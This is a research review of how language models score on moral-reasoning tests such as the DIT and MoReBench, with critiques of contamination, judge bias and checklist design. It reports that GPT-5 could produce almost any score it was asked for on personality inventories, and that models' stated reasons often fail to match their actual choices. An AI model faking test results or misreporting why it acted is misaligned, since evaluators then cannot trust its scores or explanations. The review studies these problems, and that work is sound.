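No DIT, Intermediate Concepts or Moral Competence Test scores appear to have been published for any model released in 2026, and no Moral Competence Test C-scores seem to be available for any model after GPT-4. The results above cannot be assumed to apply to current systems, especially since Claude 4.1 scored below its predecessor.

Recent research has mostly moved to other methods. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest from 2025, to answer six dilemmas in their own words. Another language model assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages, placing 55 per cent at stage 5 and 31 per cent at stage 6. GPT-4o averaged 5.22 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 5.56. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher raised the overall average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the differences among the three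 prompt styles were not statistically significant.

These averages are not comparable with P scores, and the share of stage 6 answers is suspiciously high. Trained coders using Kohlberg's interview find almost no stage 6 reasoning in people, so the model that graded the answers may have scored them higher than those coders would. Kasat and colleagues compared three such models with each other, but that comparison can't detect a tendency to score too high if all three share it.

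DeepSeek-R1 was one of the 13 models, all of which averaged stage 5 or higher, yet it had scored 35 on the DIT, close to chance. People usually find it easier to recognize a principled consideration on a list than to produce one unaided, but these results suggest the opposite for DeepSeek-R1. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes more generally that tests based on different definitions of moral competence have led to different conclusions about what models can do.

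## Does a high score mean the same in a model as in a person?

When a student gets a P score of 60, researchers usually infer that the student understands postconventional arguments and tends to use them when deciding what is right. The answers on the form don't prove this, so the inference depends on earlier studies of other people. In those studies, scores rose with education and over time, and people with higher scores tended to understand moral arguments better.

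A language model doesn't grow up or go to school, so nobody can check whether its score rises with age and education as the theory predicts. Few students have read about how researchers score the DIT, but a model may have trained on many papers about it.

Rest's evidence that people understand the statements they prefer came from asking participants to restate each one. That evidence doesn't apply to language models either. Rewording a sentence is one of the easiest tasks for a model, so the same check would reveal little about what it understands.

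A test can still work on respondents it wasn't designed for, but researchers have to show that it does. For models, they would need to show that higher P scores go with better performance on other tasks that require moral reasoning. So far there is little such evidence beyond the results from the seven chatbots that took both the DIT-2 and the Intermediate Concepts Measure for school leaders.

### Have models seen the test?

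Models have certainly seen some of the classic dilemmas. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) tested models on dilemmas including Heinz and the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. All six models recognized the trolley scenarios and cited the literature on them while working out an answer. Kohlberg's theory is standard in textbooks, so models have almost certainly trained on descriptions of it that rank principled reasoning highest.

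The DIT itself is less exposed because its original dilemmas are not freely available. Tanmay and colleagues had to buy them from the University of Alabama. No published study seems to have checked whether models have memorized the items or the scoring key.

For other questionnaires there is direct evidence. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known inventories of personality, values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. (This is a different Han from the one who gave chatbots the DIT-2.)

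| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recreate an item from its number (similarity, up to 1) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a general definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No clear baseline |
| Match an item to the trait it measures (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Convert answers into scores (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
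| Answer so as to get a given score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

Han and colleagues go too far in treating all five results as signs of contamination. Anyone who understands the word "talkative" can match it to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. When asked to recreate items, the average model came no closer to the originals than a general definition of the trait would. But GPT-5 does seem to have memorized many of the items, since it supplied nearly four fifths of the missing keywords.

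The last row matters most for interpreting scores. When researchers told people to fake a good result on the DIT, they mostly couldn't, but GPT-5 could get almost any score it was asked for on these inventories. If it could do the same on the DIT, its high scores would not show the limit of its understanding, which researchers once hoped a person's score would show. They also wouldn't show that it was aiming for a high score when nobody had asked for one. Researchers could first ask models for P scores of 20, 50 and 90 and see how close they get.

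### What the new dilemmas rule out

Memorized answers can't explain the scores from 2023. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat all did at least as well on the four dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues wrote as on the old ones. If the models had only learned which items to pick, they should have done worse on the new dilemmas. Most models did well on the new story about Timmy and the software bug.

A model that had learned what Stage 5 arguments usually sound like could pick them out in the new dilemmas, even if it had never seen the stories. Each of the four researchers wrote one story and 12 considerations modelled on the original test. All four then labelled each consideration with a Kohlberg stage and rewrote any they couldn't agree on. This is good practice for a questionnaire, but it also produces clear examples of each stage, which would be easier for such a model to identify.

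GPT-4's results give some evidence against that explanation too. It did badly on the new dilemma about Rajesh, who secretly eats meat. One consideration in that dilemma is whether society has a right to dictate what an individual eats, which sounds as principled as anything in the original test. A model that chose considerations only because they sounded principled should have done well on this dilemma.

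### Training that rewards principled language

Developers train most chatbots on human feedback, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that this can favour answers that appeal to the raters over truthful ones. Raters presumably prefer an answer about dignity and rights to one about self-interest, so this training may raise P scores whether or not it improves a model's reasoning. Tanmay and colleagues thought GPT-4's postconventional answers might come from examples in this part of its training or from a more general ability to reason. They couldn't tell which because OpenAI had not disclosed the data.

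Some training uses moral reasons directly. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. The document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed separate principles. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of the company's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied and conflicting moral views into a principle, label or score. This lets developers rank examples and count behaviours, but it also means they have decided which disagreements the model can express.

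The new constitution can't have influenced any published DIT score, because every Claude model with a score came out before 2026. Future scores will be harder to interpret if training rewards the kinds of reasons that earn points on the test. Teachers also reward students for principled reasons, and an ethics course can raise a student's score in the same superficial way. But students have had far less practice, and researchers have some evidence about how high-scoring students behave outside the test.

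### Reasoning or ventriloquism?

The free-text study by Kasat and colleagues is the most direct challenge to high scores. Its six dilemmas were Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each of the 13 models answered each dilemma three times under each of three prompts. One prompt only asked for an answer, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked the model to respond as a moral philosopher. The model acting as judge then assigned the answers, more than 600 in all, to Kohlberg's stages.

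| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers | Human baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers and about 20 per cent of the human baseline. Larger models tended to score higher, but every model averaged between 5.00 and 6.00. Averages for the six dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

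Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with the actions they chose. The two were fairly strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen model, both trained specifically for reasoning.

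They call the whole pattern "moral ventriloquism", after the dummy that seems to talk while someone else supplies the words. Models, they argue, have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning from training without going through the development it reflects in people. They present this as a hypothesis and accept that proving it would require evidence about what happens inside the models.

### Problems with the argument

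The first weakness is that no human coders checked the judging models' work. Kasat and colleagues admit that developers trained these models with human feedback too, and that they might reward principled language for its own sake. They also acknowledge a possible circularity, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to express.

The published figures don't fully agree either. In an appendix, only GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout have any Stage 4 answers, at about 11 per cent each. Across 13 models, that would be less than 2 per cent of all answers, not 10 per cent. Both sets of figures put the great majority of answers at Stages 5 and 6, so the main finding holds, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

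The human baseline is only approximate. Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large online study of whom a self-driving car should spare, along with the wider literature on moral development. The Moral Machine recorded people's choices but did not assign anyone to a Kohlberg stage. A more accurate baseline could even widen the gap, because Stage 6 is so rare in Kohlberg's interviews. For a fair comparison, the same judge would have to grade people's written answers to the same six dilemmas.

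If nearly every answer is at Stage 5 or 6, a model's average can vary by only a fraction of a stage between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues see this small variation as a sign that models ignore what each dilemma is about, but it mostly follows from the high stages of the answers and is not separate evidence. When people respond the same way to different stories, researchers count that consistency in the DIT's favour.

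They also report intraclass correlations above 0.90, which they describe as "near-robotic" consistency. The version they say they used is unaffected by differences between dilemmas that all the models share. If every model scored a full stage lower on the stolen food dilemma than on the trolley problem, the correlation could still be a perfect 1. A high correlation can show that the same models score higher on each dilemma, but not that each model scores about the same on all of them.

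The models' choices of action suggest that they did respond to the differences. Nearly all of them chose to break a rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all chose to follow the rule in the doctor dilemma. GPT-4's DIT scores also varied widely from story to story.

Moral decoupling would be a serious fault if it were real, but the study's way of detecting it is doubtful. The appendix classifies actions only as rule-breaking or rule-following, on the assumption that postconventional reasoning goes with breaking rules. But if a model answers that the doctor should tell the truth because patients have a right to know about their own bodies, it has followed a rule for a principled reason, and its reasoning doesn't conflict with its action. Kohlberg and Rest avoided this problem by grading the reasons rather than the action.

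There is no obvious reason to accept the broadest assumption, that a model that could really reason about morality would develop as people do and end up mostly at Stage 4. People pass through the earlier stages because they start as children with limited understanding, but a model that learned from adult writing might never need to. Most adults may also stop at Stage 4 because of limits that a model doesn't have.

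Kasat and colleagues offer a partial control, a Qwen model trained mainly for programming. They say it received less moral training and had a lower average stage. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, compared with 5.00 for the general Qwen model of nearly the same size. This comparison therefore does not support the idea that moral training produced the high stages.

Their best evidence is that Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 5.17, almost the same as GPT-4o's 5.22, although GPT-4o is much more capable in general. A measure that barely separates these two models probably doesn't measure how well they reason. An average above 5 is therefore weak evidence of skill. It may reflect a style that even small models pick up easily, or the six dilemmas may be so familiar that any model can give a good answer.

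### Performance and competence

A model could get a high score by weighing the considerations in a case or by reproducing what people usually write about such cases. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, named the difficulty of telling these apart the facsimile problem in a 2026 *Nature* article. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the article builds on Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge. We usually take a person's good performance as a sign of competence, but the facsimile problem makes that inference unsafe with models.

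Joshua May, who co-wrote the article, defines the moral versions of these terms in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who copies a classmate's correct answer performs well without being competent. May doesn't think current models have moral competence but says future ones might.

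The article lists two more difficulties. First, moral judgment depends on many considerations at once, and a competent judge must also know which details to ignore. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Second, moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life (pluralism), and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. Its P score might therefore reflect only the viewpoint that a particular prompt brought out.

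Haas and colleagues propose testing models on questions they can't have seen, where imitation leads to bad answers. The trade-press article *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one example, in which a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case looks like incest but lacks most of what makes incest wrong. A model that had only learned to associate certain family relationships with condemnation would probably object for the wrong reason.

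They also want researchers to ask the same question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers when asked for a short free response instead of multiple choice. This is a particular concern for the DIT, which uses only one format. The difference in format may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 did so much better in free text than on the DIT.

### Is reliable performance enough?

Some researchers and writers judge models by the quality of their answers, and by that standard models do well. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends that readers check this by giving a capable model any moral problem. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), a model's moral evaluations received higher ratings for quality than people's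 did. The model's lead was larger for acts that harmed someone than for breaches of convention.

Ratings like these are open to the same objection as the P score, because human feedback trains models to write answers that people rate highly. The 2024 study also suggests a harder comparison, with answers from people trained in ethics.

A more careful defence would be that if a model gives good answers in every kind of case it will meet, including new ones, nobody is worse off because it lacks some further inner quality. We trust a calculator without asking whether it understands arithmetic. This defence seems right but incomplete, and Haas and colleagues partly agree with it. One reason they care about competence is that it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. Testers can try only a small sample of situations, and a model that gives good answers for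 irrelevant reasons may fail when those reasons and the right ones lead to different answers.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply to a different part of the sceptical case, arguing that low scores on some recent tests reflect the tests more than the models. For one benchmark, philosophers wrote a checklist of points for each dilemma, and leading models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of those points. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write their own checklists, the models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. A point missing from a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model would fail to identify it.

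The small models' scores make this result harder to interpret. Mistral 7B, an early model, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. A sceptic could reply that listing considerations must be easy if a model this weak does it so well. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

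### What evidence would separate the two views?

A result helps to decide between reasoning and imitation only if one of them makes it more likely than the other. In odds form,

new odds of reasoning = old odds × P(result if reasoning) ÷ P(result if imitating)

A model that reasoned well would probably give Stage 5 or 6 answers to classic dilemmas most of the time, and so would a good imitator. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.90, such an answer would hardly change the odds that the model was reasoning rather than imitating. A high P score is weak evidence for the same reason. A more useful test would give a reasoner and an imitator different results.

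Existing tests seldom do this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed evaluations and found that most check whether models match human judgments. *Position* (2026), summarising the same survey, says that even studies that examine a model's reasons tend to rely on surface checks or subjective ratings and don't test whether the reasons support the decision. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that most scenarios point out the moral features in advance, as the DIT does with its list of considerations.

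One promising method is to change a story and see whether the answer changes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* describes three simulated jobs in which nine leading models had to take or decline an action. In one, a monitoring system detects a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, which should not affect a model's decision. They also wrote five levels of severity, which in the leak scenario ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. As the harm grew, a model could reasonably switch from waiting to acting, but it should not have switched back and forth.

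No model met the study's conditions in all three jobs. In the worst case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. If an imitator were ten times as likely as a reasoner to shift this much, even odds that the model was reasoning would fall to 1 to 10. The shift would also count against the model on the performance view, since nobody could rely on it. But this was the most extreme case, and no people took the test, so the study doesn't show how much better a person would do. Passing would not prove competence either. A system that always waited for a human would be perfectly stable, although it would fail the scenarios in which everyone affected wanted it to act.

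Researchers could adapt this method to the DIT by rewriting the famine considerations. The postconventional ones would use plain words, such as "Would most people be better off if he took the food?", and the personal-interest ones would use elevated language about Singh's dignity and fundamental claims. A respondent who followed the meaning would rank the items much as before, while one who followed the vocabulary would switch to the personal-interest items. Researchers would need to give both versions to people as well as models, because some students probably choose items by how they sound.

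Researchers could also check whether a model's stated reason affects its decision. If a model says Singh should steal because his family is close to starving, they could give it a version in which the family has enough food for a month. The recommendation should then change, or the model should at least give a different reason. If it kept recommending theft even when its stated reasons no longer applied, those reasons would probably not explain its choice.

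## Can models find the moral issues when the test does not list them?

A doctor who reasons well about dilemmas can still harm a patient by failing to notice that anything is wrong. The DIT can't detect this failure because it presents a dilemma and lists 12 considerations for respondents to choose from. Even without the list, the famine story would reveal much of the answer. Kilov and colleagues describe how writers of such stories keep the details that matter and cut the rest, use loaded words such as "steal", and usually finish with a choice between two actions. Readers also assume that every detail in a short story is there for a reason.

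The DIT lists the issues for the people who take it, so it does not test moral sensitivity, the first of Rest's four components. Bebeau repeats Rest's point that even well-intentioned people can miss a moral problem. In her test, dentists have to spot the problem in a recorded drama for themselves. Bebeau, Rest and Yamoor found in 1985 that sensitivity and moral judgment were only moderately related. If the correlation were 0.3, about 40 of every 100 people in the upper half on the DIT would be in the lower half for sensitivity.

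Research on language models has rarely tested whether they can find the moral issues themselves. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers and found that almost all of them gave models scenarios with the moral features already picked out. By their assessment, only one, which used text adventure games, made models find the morally relevant details in a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs to know more before judging.

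### One case in two formats

Suppose Mrs Hale, who is 81, is about to go home after a hip operation. In a DIT-style version, the story says that a junior doctor, Amir, suspects her son of mistreating her and must decide whether to delay her discharge. Respondents then rank considerations such as these:

1. Would a delay annoy the consultant who will write Amir's reference?
2. Does hospital policy let a junior doctor delay a discharge?
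3. Is a patient's consent worth anything if she is afraid to refuse?

The other version never mentions mistreatment. It gives the respondent Mrs Hale's file and asks for a discharge summary:

- Walks 20 metres with a frame
- Allergic to penicillin
- Son visits daily and answers questions for her
- Bed by the window
- Has lost 6 kg since March
- Likes crosswords
- Son keeps her bank card
- Transport home at 10 a.m.
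- Yellowing bruises on both upper arms
- Retired bus driver
- Told the night nurse she would rather stay
- Wears reading glasses

Five of these facts suggest that something may be wrong at home. A good response would recommend talking to Mrs Hale alone before she leaves, but it would not accuse the son, because each fact has an innocent explanation.

The list can show whether a respondent cares more about consent than about a reference once someone else has raised the suspicion, but not whether the respondent would have become suspicious without help. The file can show whether they notice the problem, but if they miss it, their answer doesn't show how they would have weighed it.

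A test that uses files also has to penalize respondents who flag everything, because otherwise a model could do well just by writing long answers. One possible score is the share of relevant facts flagged minus the share of irrelevant facts flagged. Someone who flags all 12 facts gets 5/5 − 7/7 = 0, while someone who flags the five relevant facts and the reading glasses gets 5/5 − 1/7 = 0.86.

The instruction also matters, because asking a model to list the morally relevant facts reveals that there are some to find, whereas asking it to write a discharge summary does not.

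### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognizing what further information would help. They ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025.

The first used 12 published stories, including Heinz and one about whether Rajesh should rent a house if he has to keep secret that he eats meat. Twenty-two people without philosophical training, recruited online, each answered questions about three stories, and the researchers kept the best answer to each story. They used each model's first answer. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

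A statistical model turned these choices into a coefficient, β, for each language model, with the people's answers set at zero. The chance that raters prefer the model's answer to the person's is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

A β of 0.33 means the model wins 58 per cent of the time, and a β of −0.35 means it wins 41 per cent.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them in neutral language. A moral philosopher chose 12 of them. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The story mentions the weather, a passing train, Ethan's build and three thin children in worn clothes who try to hug him, but it never states that the children might need help. Ethan rejects the home, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

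This time 586 people compared the answers, which now included some from professional philosophers. The table lists every model that differed significantly from the people without philosophical training.

| Task | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek V3 0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
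| Weighting them | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
| Reaching a judgment | Llama 3.3 0.20 | None |
| Recognizing missing information | DeepSeek V3 0.22, Llama 3.3 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead |

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which is fair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but too strong for the models as a group. Each experiment compared six models with people on five tasks, giving 30 comparisons. In the first experiment, models did better than people in 13 comparisons and worse in none. In the second, they did worse in five and better in one, with no clear difference in the other 24. All five worse results were in identifying or weighting features, where irrelevant details should hurt performance most.

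The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of about five for each story. If the quality of answers follows a normal curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This makes the models' lead in the first experiment more impressive, and their losses in the second don't show that they did worse than a typical person.

The experiments differed in more than the irrelevant details. The second set of stories was new to the models and used more neutral wording. The human answers came from a new group, and most of the raters lived in Britain instead of North America. If the second set of human answers was better than the first, every model would look worse by comparison. Giving models the same stories with and without the irrelevant details would isolate the effect of those details.

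The raters may not have been good judges of moral sensitivity either. They rated the philosophers no higher than the other people on any task. Philosophers may be no better at spotting moral issues, or the raters may have responded to style, which Kilov and colleagues list as a possible problem. On average, 72 to 73 per cent of raters agreed on which answer was better. This is not far above the 61 to 64 per cent expected if the 8 to 12 raters in each comparison had chosen at random.

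Even the second experiment doesn't test noticing in Bebeau's sense. The instructions told the models that they would get questions about the moral aspects of a story, and most of the stories still ended with a question about what someone should do. Ethan's story comes closest to Mrs Hale's file, but the instructions had already prompted the models to look for a moral problem.

### Scoring an answer against a checklist

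*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces raters' impressions with a detailed checklist for each case. In some of its 1,000 scenarios, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system has to act. For example, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, at least 20 per scenario, and a second expert reviewed each list.

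Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response satisfies a positive criterion by doing what it describes and a negative one by avoiding the fault it describes.

score = 100 × (total weight of satisfied criteria ÷ total weight of all criteria), ignoring minus signs

Suppose Mrs Hale's file had three criteria: connects the bruises with the son's control over her (+3), suggests speaking to her alone (+2), and accuses the son without evidence (−3). A response that meets only the first criterion earns 3 points for the connection and 3 for not accusing the son, so it scores 100 × (3 + 3) ÷ 8 = 75. This calculation follows the paper's written description because the printed formula would reward a response for committing a fault.

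Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, judges whether a response meets each criterion. It scored 76 in its worst category when compared with experts' marks on a sample of responses, on a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect (F1). The main results are for the reasoning that models produce before their final answer. Companies often release only a summary of that reasoning, in which case the judge used the summary.

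| What the criteria check | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied by 14 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logic: how the considerations bear on each other | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful guidance on the options | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| No harmful or illegal advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives lower averages for harm (77.5 per cent) and logic (41.5 per cent), but averaging the scores it lists for the 14 models gives the figures shown here.

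Chiu and colleagues suggest that models do best on harm because developers have worked so hard to prevent it, and that training in mathematics and code has not fully carried over to moral arguments. In one of their examples, a school is considering an AI chess tutor. GPT-5-mini identified the risk that students who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

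The scoring probably explains part of the gap too. An empty response would satisfy every negative criterion, such as avoiding harmful advice. To satisfy a criterion about logic, a response usually has to explain how one consideration affects another, which favours models that write out more of their reasoning. In several model families, the smallest or middle-sized model got the highest score, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

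Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this suspicion. It satisfied 26.9 per cent of the logic criteria, the lowest share of the 14 models. But it came first, with 75.1 out of 100, when Zhu and Lazar scored the open-ended responses of 13 models against the same checklists. The short summaries of its reasoning may have left out what its answers contained.

A score of 50 or 60 is also better than it sounds. To check the benchmark, 11 experts wrote reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the cases. Their best efforts averaged 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Thirty cases are too few for a firm comparison with models, but the scores show that even a good answer by a philosopher leaves out much of what another philosopher put on the list.

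### Were the checklists too strict?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026) reanalyses *MoReBench*, the benchmark on which models covered more of the philosophers' points when they wrote their own checklists than when they just answered. That result shows what models can identify when asked for a full list. The original scores may still accurately measure what models raise unasked, which matters more to someone like Mrs Hale.

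Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side had listed, and the models had 2.26 times as many as the philosophers. They chose 100 cases that favoured the philosophers, so the ratio might be higher overall. However, many of the models' extra points are about how to write a good answer, such as framing the dilemma fairly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the totals are close, with 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the philosophers.

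Rewriting the checklists had the largest effect. Under the *MoReBench* instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro applied that rule and rewrote 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria for the public cases, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria combined too many requirements, so part of this rise is a fair correction. But a more general criterion is easier to satisfy, and both models that did the rewriting were among the 13 that benefited. In Mrs Hale's case, "connects the bruises with the son's control over her" might become "considers whether the patient is at risk". A cautious model could satisfy the second version with a stock sentence about vulnerable patients, without noticing the bruises. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored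 88.9, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

The June paper therefore substantially qualifies the results of *MoReBench*, but it does not overturn the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, who included Lazar. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model can do well on checklists and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out what matters. They cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

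### Knowing what people value and applying a principle

*Position*, published in August 2026, questions what existing scores mean and reports no new ones. It separates the value problem from the norm problem. In the value problem, a model has to reflect what people care about. Formally, the model predicts P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgments j that a population π would give on a question q. In the norm problem, the model has to derive a judgment by applying the principles of a moral theory to the relevant facts. A model might correctly predict that 90 per cent of doctors would delay Mrs Hale's discharge without being able to say which principle justifies the delay or which facts make that principle apply.

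According to the paper, most tests address only the value problem. *MoReBench* also examines reasoning, and in 150 additional scenarios models must argue from one of five named theories. The models met about 65 per cent of the criteria for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning and 57 per cent for contractarian reasoning, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. But *Position* objects that the benchmark has no shared account of what each theory requires, so a low score could mean that a model doesn't understand a principle or can't apply it.

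It also criticizes a second version of the *MoReBench* score, which multiplies the original score by 1,000 and divides it by the average response length in characters. This correction was meant to stop models from gaining points by writing more, but it can reward saying too little. A model that averages 60 points in 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that averages 40 points in 1,000 characters stays at 40.

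Nobody has a general method for determining which features of a situation matter, and this is the objection that bears most directly on moral sensitivity. Test designers can reward only the features they thought of, and the same limit applies to every checklist, including those that models write. If a model mentioned a danger to Mrs Hale that no expert had listed, it would get no credit, just as a DIT respondent gets none for a good consideration that isn't among the 12 listed.

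### How far the evidence reaches

Zhu and Lazar tested the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on cases that already present a dilemma. The models that did worse than people on the stories with irrelevant details were considerably older. Newer models might do better, and testing them on the same 12 stories would take little effort, but the stories are now public and may have entered training data.

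Like the DIT, all of these tests score words rather than actions. Kilov's raters compared written answers, and the judge in *MoReBench* looks for statements in a text. Bebeau's dentists have to speak to a patient, but only a recorded one. A model could list Mrs Hale's bruises among the relevant facts and still send her home at 10 a.m. if its next task were to confirm her transport.

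## Do models act on the moral reasons they rank highest?

A model could rank a patient's safety above hospital routine and still send Mrs Hale home on schedule. Its ranking and its conduct could differ in three ways. It might choose an action that doesn't fit the reasons it ranked highest for the same dilemma. It might endorse a value in general but ignore it when judging a particular case. Or it might judge the case well on a test but act differently when given a task and tools. Researchers have studied all three, mostly with questionnaires other than the DIT. No published study seems to have given models the DIT and then observed what they did in a task.

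### Reasons and choices in the same dilemma

Researchers could calculate the DIT's Utilizer score, which compares how a respondent ranks moral reasons with the action they choose, from the forms that models have already filled in. The 2023 models' answers to the Webster dilemma hint that rankings and choices don't always match.

A more direct way to find out which reason a choice depends on is to vary the options. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most. From its choices in 400 such problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each attribute carried:

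log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d is the number of levels by which A leads B on an attribute, and β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose β is 1.0 for safety and 0.6 for efficacy. If drug A is one level ahead on safety and two on efficacy, safety contributes 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 and efficacy contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so efficacy best explains the choice.

On 100 new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80 per cent of the time, but the attribute a model named was the one that best explained its choice only 61 per cent of the time. If the attribute levels were random, a model would match almost as often, roughly 50 to 60 per cent of the time, by naming any attribute on which its chosen option was better, because there are often only one or two such attributes. The match rate varied widely. GPT-5-mini matched in 85 per cent of policy choices when it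 reasoned first, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning matched in 37 per cent of software choices.

The values that models state also match their advice only partly. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had four models mark which of ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, they would encourage in a given dilemma. In a separate task, the models wrote advice for the person facing it, and another model labelled the values the advice promoted. Agreement was between 0.44 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random labels would score about 0.30. Agreement fell for three of the four models when they reasoned first.

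The same data also support a milder reading. GPT-4o's stated and expressed values differed by an average of only 0.34 on a scale from −1 (discourage) to +1 (encourage), so at least 66 per cent of the labels matched exactly. Many of the mismatches are probably omissions rather than contradictions, because the scoring treats a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, and a short reply can hardly mention ten values.

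Whether models give their reasons before or after choosing may also affect which reasons they give. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues of more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained their choice afterwards. In the DIT the choice comes first, so Haidt's worry about reasons that come after the verdict may apply to models too.

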